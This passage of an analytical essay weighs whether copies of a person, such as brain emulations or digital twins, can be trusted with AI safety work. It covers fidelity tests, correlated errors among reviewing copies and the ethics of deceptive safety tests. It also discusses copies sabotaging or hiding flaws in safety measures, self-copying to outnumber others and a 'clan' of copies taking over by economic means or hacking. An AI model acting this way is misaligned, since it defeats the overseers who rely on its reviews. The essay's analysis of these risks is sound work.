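More seriously, the limit applies only to decisions like those in the test. Suppose the copy never fails on routine decisions but publishes half of the dangerous findings it comes across. It will never fail in a test of only routine decisions, however long the test runs. If 2% of its decisions at work involve dangerous findings, it will fail on 1% of all decisions, ten times the supposed limit.

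The developer can include more of the dangerous cases in the test. If the copy handles 300 of them without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate for that kind of decision is 1%. Such decisions make up 2% of the work, so failures on them would affect at most 0.02% of all decisions. But somebody has to think of the category first and then write 300 realistic examples, and Brock's whole career provides only two. The copy must also behave at work as it did in the test, which is doubtful if it can tell the difference.

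### Checking the method on known brains

With an emulation, developers can also test the procedure before applying it to a person. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the participants discuss Anders Sandberg's idea of a "neural pretty printer", which would disguise an artificial network as brain tissue:

1. Take a network that performs a known calculation.
2. Convert its units into realistic model neurons with ion channels.
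3. Fold the neurons into a three-dimensional block of simulated tissue.
4. Simulate the images that a microscope would produce.
5. Give a team only the images and ask them to recover the network.

The Carboncopies Foundation already runs a similar test, *The Brain Emulation Challenge*, which offers teams scans of virtual tissue in a series of increasingly difficult levels. Because the organisers built the tissue, they can compare its wiring, activity and behaviour with those of the circuit a team recovers. They also give the team a list of changes that would correct the recovered wiring.

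However, virtual tissue contains only the biology that its makers included. If living neurons depend on a process nobody has discovered, a team could get a perfect score with a method that misses it. Organoids recorded alive and then scanned avoid this problem because the tissue is real. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) describes a similar dataset from a mouse, for which a consortium recorded about 75,000 neurons for around two hours and mapped a cubic millimetre of the same animal's brain, at a cost of $100 million. Researchers could build a model from the map and part of the recordings, then test whether it predicts the rest.

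Sandberg warned that a bad brain model may still predict well, because brain models have so many adjustable numbers. For example, one synapse might release its chemical in response to half the signals it receives and cause a response of 2 units each time, while another releases for a quarter of them and causes a response of 4. Both average 1 unit per signal, so a model fitted to averages could confuse them. A rapid series of signals would help tell them apart, because the synapse that releases more readily usually weakens sooner. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests to include interventions like this, and note that the field has no standard criteria for judging an emulation.

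To test whether emulation preserves memory, researchers could toss a coin for each of ten worms to decide which of two smells it learns to approach, then have another team scan the worms and build emulations without knowing the results. If the method preserved none of this learning, there would be a 1 in 1,024 chance that all ten emulations preferred the smell their worm was trained to approach. The researchers could then test the update rules by teaching the emulations something new and comparing their progress with that of living worms. Schons mentions a different standard, the "embodied" Turing test, which a digital animal passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from a recording of a real animal. All current brain models fail it. Passing would show that an emulation behaves like a real animal of its species, but not that it remembers what the scanned animal had learned.

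### When the scan destroys the original

Scanning Brock's brain at the resolution an emulation needs would kill her, and most of the tests above need her alive. Her past decisions would be no substitute, because an emulation with her memories would remember making them. She could not answer new cases for comparison, and nobody could compare six months of the emulation's development with six months of hers.

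The Fudan University simulation avoided this problem because the mathematician Jianfeng Feng used a harmless MRI scan of his own brain. According to Schons, Feng's team compared the brain signals that the model predicted with his real ones and found moderate correlations. But each measured signal averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons, so the comparison shows almost nothing about whether the model would decide as Feng does.

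Brock's colleagues could still question the emulation, and the procedure might have a good record of preserving animals' memories. But animals don't make decisions such as whether to publish a finding, so whoever first relied on a human emulation's judgement would be trusting that the procedure also preserves scruples.

### Looking inside

If testers could see why a copy makes its decisions, they wouldn't have to wait for a rare failure to happen. But according to the 2026 memo on emulation's role in the AI transition, people can see much less of an emulated person's internal states than of a language model's, and developers will probably have put far more effort into designing and testing language models.

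Engineers would have equal access to both kinds of copy. An emulation is software, so they could read any variable, change a single synapse and run the same minute again. But they would find the emulation harder to interpret. Researchers can already find and adjust features related to deception in a language model, whereas nobody knows how 170 trillion synapses would encode Brock's scruples. Experiments on the emulation would also be expensive, since a hundred one-hour runs at $40,000 each would cost $4 million.

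The memo is probably right about the present, but even language models are hard to interpret. Ye and colleagues tried to give each twin its owner's personality by adding a pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. At first, only 0.4% of the vector's strength was specific to the person. Even after the researchers corrected this, using a vector to increase a personality trait slightly lowered the model's score for that trait on a questionnaire. Adding a person's own vector also predicted their speech no better than adding no vector. The usual checks on training and output had not revealed any of these problems.

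An imitation learner trained only on Brock's record would be just as open to inspection, but researchers would have to work out its features from scratch. If the copy were built on an openly available language model, researchers could use existing tools to inspect it, and the developer could compare the model's internals before and after it learned from Brock. If they had barely changed, the copy could hardly have acquired her judgement.

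An emulation has an advantage over the other two because living brains provide a standard for judging it. Sandberg's proposed check on the causes of its responses relies on this standard. If the emulation rejected a result, but the activity behind its decision looked nothing like the brain activity of a person who has noticed a mistake, its makers would know to investigate, even if Brock would have rejected the result too.

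## What could go wrong if safety work is handed to copies?

Suppose a copy of Brock passes every test its developer can devise, and the developer then asks a thousand copies to review a plan for containing a powerful AI system. If Brock tends to overlook one way that such plans fail, the copies probably will too, so a thousand approvals may be little better evidence than one that the plan will work.

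### A thousand copies with the same blind spot

Let each copy estimate how likely the plan is to fail. The error in an estimate has a part that all the copies share and a part that belongs to one copy alone. Let σ² be the variance of a single copy's error, a measure of how large such errors typically are, and let ρ be the correlation between any two copies' errors. The shared part then has a variance of ρσ², and the individual part (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging N estimates divides the variance of the individual part by N but leaves the shared part as it was:

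variance of the average = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

For a thousand copies with ρ = 0.8:

σ²(0.8 + 0.2/1,000) ≈ 0.80σ²

For ten varied reviewers with ρ = 0.2:

σ²(0.2 + 0.8/10) = 0.28σ²

A million copies would still have a combined error variance of 0.80σ². The ten reviewers would do better even if each had 2.5 times the error variance of a single copy.

The same problem affects copies that check one another. Suppose a copy and its checker each miss 10 flaws in every 100. If their misses are independent, the checker overlooks one of the 10 flaws the copy missed. If their misses have a correlation of 0.2, it overlooks about three, and at 0.8, about eight. In the chain of a hundred copies that pass on their work in notes, a checker that caught two bad days in ten instead of nine would cut the chance of success from 90% to 45%.

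Nobody has measured ρ, the correlation between errors, for copies of a person. The closest data come from *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), which sampled the same language model several times and had the samples vote on which of two answers was better. The samples' errors had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for one family of models and 0.66 to 0.71 for another. A formula that assumed independent votes typically got the accuracy of the combined vote wrong by eight or nine percentage points, while one that included the correlation was never off by more than two.

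Copies of Brock that had spent months on different projects might make more varied mistakes and so be better at checking each other's work. But those months would also give their values more time to drift, so the copies could become less like the person the developer trusted.

AI systems that copy no one share mistakes as well. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the panel worth this many independent votes:

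9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

By the same formula, the thousand copies are worth 1.25 independent votes and the ten varied reviewers are worth 3.6. Kohli's nine models were all wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, and when they were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The panel did about as well as its best member on this task and worse on two others. Human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes.

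Buying models from several companies gives less variety than it seems to, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models on 568 yes-or-no questions. These figures probably overstate the problem, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and every forecaster faces the same outcomes. For example, two forecasters who sensibly answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

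Another danger is that models favour their own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a committee of models from five families reduced this bias for four of its five members on a coding benchmark. Some bias remained after the vote, partly because the judges accepted the same faulty answers. Copies of Brock might be similarly lenient towards arguments that sound like their own.

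A thousand copies of one person look worse on this risk than a mixed group of ordinary AI systems. Copies of ten different researchers could be better than either, if each copy kept what was distinctive about its original. Digital twins built on one language model may not keep those differences. The twins that Peng and colleagues made were too alike, and twins of ten researchers would also share any mistakes that come from the underlying model.

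### Choosing the people

A perfect copy of a dangerous person would also be dangerous. *3. Uploading*, an essay on the ethics of emulation, warns against assuming that emulated people would be safe because they have human values. A person can have human desires without caring about other people's desires, and people use locks because they can't rely on everyone to care about them. The essay uses "aligned" to describe an agent that wants nothing for itself and helps others, a standard that even good parents don't meet.

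That is more than most safety work requires. Someone who wants a salary and a nice flat can still check a proof honestly. The standard matters more as the copies gain power, since people with selfish aims usually behave well partly because others can stop them.

A reader of *Alignment as uploading with more steps* argued that some people should not be copied, because an AI system perfectly aligned with them would threaten everyone else. The reader's examples were a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people, a manipulative elected official, and religious ancestors who were sincere and otherwise decent but wanted communities where the government punished disagreement.

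Cole Wyeth, who wrote the post, considers this a much smaller risk than unaligned AI. He wants to emulate more than ten people once the technology is well tested, and perhaps eventually everyone. He would choose the first groups carefully, and he thinks that if some members turned out to be evil, the others would band together and enforce norms, as people do now.

Suppose the selection is good enough that each chosen person has only a 2% chance of being dangerous. The chance of at least one dangerous person is:

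among 10 people: 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

among 100 people: 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A larger group is therefore more likely to include someone dangerous, but it also has more people to restrain them. Wyeth's answer works if decent people remain the majority. Unlike a living criminal, a dangerous emulation with enough computers could quickly copy itself until it outnumbered the other 99.

*3. Uploading* suggests that a person and all their copies should share one vote and one set of rights. This would stop anyone from winning an election by copying themselves, but it wouldn't stop a thousand copies from doing a thousand times the work or controlling the computers that everyone else runs on. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon raises the possibility that a "clan" descended from a single upload could take over by economic means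 or by hacking. Copies of one person might cooperate unusually easily, although their indexical values, such as each copy's concern for itself, could also divide them.

### Power and private servers

Careful selection also can't show how a decent person would behave with far more power than anyone has had. *3. Uploading* cites the poor record of autocrats but notes that people who become autocrats may not be typical. Brock has never sought power, which is a point in her favour. But her refusal to publish two findings doesn't show what she would do if a government depended on her copies and nobody could overrule them.

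Another of Wyeth's readers worried more about the people who own the computers. An owner could fill a private server with emulations and do anything to them undetected. The reader argued that democracies are stable partly because their citizens could rise up, which emulated people on a private server could not do. Laws protecting emulations might therefore weaken over time in favour of whoever could still influence the government.

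Wyeth replied that nobody can predict what a society of emulations would be like, and that people would put enormous effort into planning once the technology looked practical. He hopes to be among the early emulations and to help shape the laws and culture. He accepts that preventing extreme suffering would be a serious challenge, and mentions that countries with laws against animal cruelty still have factory farms. He gives reasons to expect a plan but doesn't offer one, and the people in the best position to make it would also have the most to gain from private servers.

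Ordinary AI could concentrate power sooner, because the chips needed for one emulation could run hundreds or thousands of copies of a leading AI model. At $40,000 an hour, emulations are also an unlikely choice for a dictator who wants obedient workers. The particular danger of copying people is that the copies have ambitions of their own from the start. Developers can try to train an ordinary system without personal ambition, though emergent misalignment shows that its character can change for the worse. Removing Brock's ambition from her copies would change who they are, so her record would no longer be a guide to how they would behave.

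### Safety tests as mistreatment

If copies are conscious, some of the best ways to make them safe may be seriously unethical. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) illustrates this with a story about Emma, an emulation that a company builds in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers.

The company repeatedly tricks Emma into thinking she has escaped, then gives her fake chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. When she chooses badly, engineers erase her memory, adjust her brain and test her again. She works best when she thinks she has just come back from a holiday, so they keep returning her to that state. They put her through bereavement and betrayal to see whether her goals survive, and create short-lived copies of her to solve parts of a problem. By the time she goes on sale, she and her copies have lived through about ten billion years of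 testing.

Bradley and Saad identify ten likely wrongs in this treatment: creating Emma just to use her, destroying copies of her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, watching her constantly, exploiting her work, confining her, stunting her abilities and giving her no political voice. They argue that each wrong needs an answer before anyone tries to align such a mind, and that there may be others people can't yet imagine, but they don't claim that aligning it ethically is impossible.

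The conflict is hard to avoid because safety tests often work only if the copy is treated in ways that are wrong. If Emma knows she is being tested, her good behaviour is weak evidence of how she would act otherwise, so her makers have a reason to lie to her. Salamon lists as a safety advantage of emulation that a person can be reset and tested again from the same starting point, though she adds that moral objections might prevent this. If Brock's developer ran ten copies of her for six months to look for value drift, he would then have ten people with different memories and would need a good reason to switch any of them off.

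Bradley and Saad consider several ways the company could defend its treatment of Emma. It could give her enough pleasure to outweigh her suffering, but doing someone a favour doesn't usually give you the right to harm them, and pleasure for a later copy doesn't compensate one that engineers have already deleted. The company could also argue that humanity's safety justifies the harm. Bradley and Saad answer that people have excused many atrocities by appealing to their own group's interests, so the bar should be very high. Shaping Emma to want her treatment doesn't help much either, because the company would have to shape her before she could agree to being shaped.

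Because Brock exists before her copy does, she could read the test plan and agree to resets and deception in advance, as patients agree to a trial in which they may get a placebo. Her emulation would remember agreeing, but it might change its mind once the resets began, and another reset would erase its objection. A developer who took consent seriously would have to let the copy withdraw, even if that ended the safety tests.

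An emulation might not be conscious, since some theories hold that consciousness requires biology. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to put the chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests at 50% or more. They think it unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance that her interests matter about as much as a human's. At 1%, ten billion years of testing would count in expectation as 100 million years of human life.

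The story's scale is far beyond what foreseeable hardware could support. By the estimates in the 2026 memo on emulation's role in the AI transition, all the world's AI chips at the end of that year could run about 2,000 emulations. At five times human speed, they would together live 10,000 years in one calendar year. But deceiving or deleting even one emulated person could be a grave wrong.

Mistreating copies is also a safety problem. *3. Uploading* predicts that emulated people would resent being slaves or second-class citizens like anyone else, and that those who expected such treatment would refuse to be copied. In the discussion below the essay, its author argues that technology makes sabotage more effective, so an advanced society can't risk having even a few skilled people who hate it. An overworked copy of Brock would know how to hide a flaw in a safety measure. One reader would still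 accept enslaving and experimenting on an emulation if humanity's survival depended on it, but this would give the copy a motive to deceive the people relying on it.

Ordinary AI systems raise the same moral question, with more uncertainty. Bradley and Saad extend their argument to capable successors of today's language models, arguing that some may show enough signs of consciousness to deserve moral consideration. A digital twin would probably be in the same position as the language model it runs on. The case for moral concern is stronger for an emulation because it reproduces the causal structure of a brain that everyone agrees is conscious. A developer who wants to minimise the risk of mistreatment therefore has a reason to prefer ordinary AI for work that doesn't require a particular person.

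### Research that may help AI builders first

Emulation research could do harm even if no one ever completes an emulation. Critics make roughly this argument:

1. Nobody can go straight from no emulation to a complete one. Researchers will first learn to reproduce parts of the brain, such as a rule by which neurons learn.
2. Some of those parts will be useful for building AI, and AI companies are better equipped than emulation researchers to exploit them.
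3. The parts won't bring human values with them, because a copy has to be nearly complete before it cares about what its original cares about.
4. Emulation research therefore makes AI more dangerous until it fully succeeds, and most projects will stall before then.

A project could try to keep its results secret, but it would need many people for many years, and its methods would probably leak. It could try to copy the brain without understanding it, but it would still have to develop tools that let others study the brain's parts. It could also use machine learning to fill the gaps in the biology. That would produce a working mind sooner, but the mind would be less like the original, and its learning habits would come from the training instead of the person.

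The critics concede that mapping the brain's wiring without working out its learning rules might do little harm or even help. They also concede that if AI companies had already discovered the brain's most useful algorithms, an emulation project would reveal little that was new to them.

The 2026 memo reaches a much less worrying estimate by multiplying two guesses. Neuroscience accounts for about 3% of progress in AI, and $100 million is about 7% of what the world spends each year on the relevant neuroscience:

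0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021 years, or about 0.8 days

The memo's range is 0.2 to 4 days. Only two of the 20 major deep learning advances listed in the memo owed much to neuroscience: the original idea of a neural network in 1958 and the convolutional network in 1989.

The critics reasonably reply that little has passed from neuroscience to AI so far because brain emulation hasn't got far, so the historical record can't show what would happen if a project came close to success. Both views could be right if $100 million is too little to bring a project close to success. A programme costing hundreds of billions of dollars might be much more dangerous than scaling up the same calculation would suggest.

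The memo calls a speed-up of this size negligible, but its estimate of what the same money would achieve is also tiny, a reduction in the risk of catastrophe of about 3 in a million. Suppose that an extra year to prepare for advanced AI would lower the risk by one percentage point. Bringing AI forward by 0.8 days would then raise it by:

0.01 × 0.0021 = 21 in a million

That is seven times the benefit. On the memo's figures, the spending does more good than harm only if an extra year of preparation is worth less than about 0.14 percentage points. All these inputs are guesses, but a day is clearly long enough to matter in this comparison.

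Other approaches carry a similar risk. The critics believe that published research on aligning ordinary AI has already helped companies make AI more capable. Training an imitation learner on Brock's files would reveal less, because it mostly uses methods those companies already have. But Wyeth's version needs a program that keeps learning as people do, and such a program would be valuable to any company building AI.

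### Faster researchers and less human rivals

If emulations arrived before AGI, they might not delay it. Salamon argues that if human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster. She concludes that a world with emulations is unstable and will either move on to AGI or somehow stop the research. Emulation also requires brain scanning, neuroscience and better hardware, all of which would help people build brain-like AI.

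She still thought, tentatively, that emulation would probably improve the odds. A project that was four years ahead of its rivals and could run researchers at a thousand times human speed would have 4,000 years of thinking time for safety work. At five times human speed, which is more plausible on foreseeable hardware, the same lead would give it 20 years. That would still be valuable, but only if the project used the time for safety and its rivals stayed behind. If AGI arrives before emulation, as predicted in the memo, emulated researchers can't make it arrive sooner, though they could still speed up whatever comes next.

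Competition would also affect how developers treat their copies. Suppose an emulation works for eight hours a day and spends the other 16 resting, sleeping and talking to friends. If it runs at the same speed all day, each hour of work costs three times as much as it would if the emulation worked nonstop. A rival could avoid the extra cost by restoring a rested version every eight hours. Another could remove the emulation's desire for friends. Each such change would make the emulation cheaper to run but less like the person people trusted.

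The same pressure applies to intelligence. *3. Uploading* describes a race in which someone who enhanced themselves early would still be at the mercy of anyone who went further, and concludes that people would need well-aligned AI to police emulations. On that view, emulation depends on AI alignment and so can't replace it. Salamon also warns that a brain can quickly become inhuman once people start editing it.

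A company may justify cutting corners by saying that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise win. Bradley and Saad point out that this excuse is partly self-fulfilling, since each company that acts on it gives the others more reason to do the same. Companies that build ordinary AI face the same temptation to neglect safety. Copies carry an added risk, because making them more capable may make them less like the people they were copied from, and that resemblance is the main reason to trust them.

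### Trust that the copy has not earned

Brock earned her reputation while colleagues reviewed her work, an employer could dismiss her, and she could make only one decision at a time. Thousands of her copies might work at several times her speed on problems that few people could check. They could all make the same mistake at once and harm every project before anyone noticed, whereas a mistake by Brock herself usually harms only one.

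A developer who relies on a copy because of Brock's record has to believe that the copy matched her when it was made, that it still does, and that Brock herself would deserve trust in the copy's position. If each belief has a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is 0.9³, or about 73%. Fidelity tests can provide evidence about the first two but not the third, because even a perfect copy would only do what Brock would do, and nobody has seen her in that position.

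Familiarity could make the problem worse. Brock's colleagues may check a report less carefully than they would a stranger's because they recognise her style and the kind of argument she makes. A thousand reports that agree may reassure them further, although by the earlier calculation they amount to little more than one opinion.

An AI system that isn't a copy of anyone doesn't inherit a person's reputation, so people may be more willing to ask for evidence from its own work. They can still trust it too much because it writes fluently or because another AI system with the same blind spots has approved its work. It is cheaper to run than a copy, so a developer can run far more trials before giving it authority. But it has no original who can say what the right decision would have been when no measurement can settle the matter.

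A developer could treat a copy of Brock as a new employee with an excellent reference. The copy could begin by reviewing work that other people also review, and gain authority only over the kinds of decision it had repeatedly made well. It would soon have its own record on routine decisions, but not on decisions like withholding a dangerous finding, which Brock herself has made only twice in fifteen years. For those, the developer would still be relying on her reputation.
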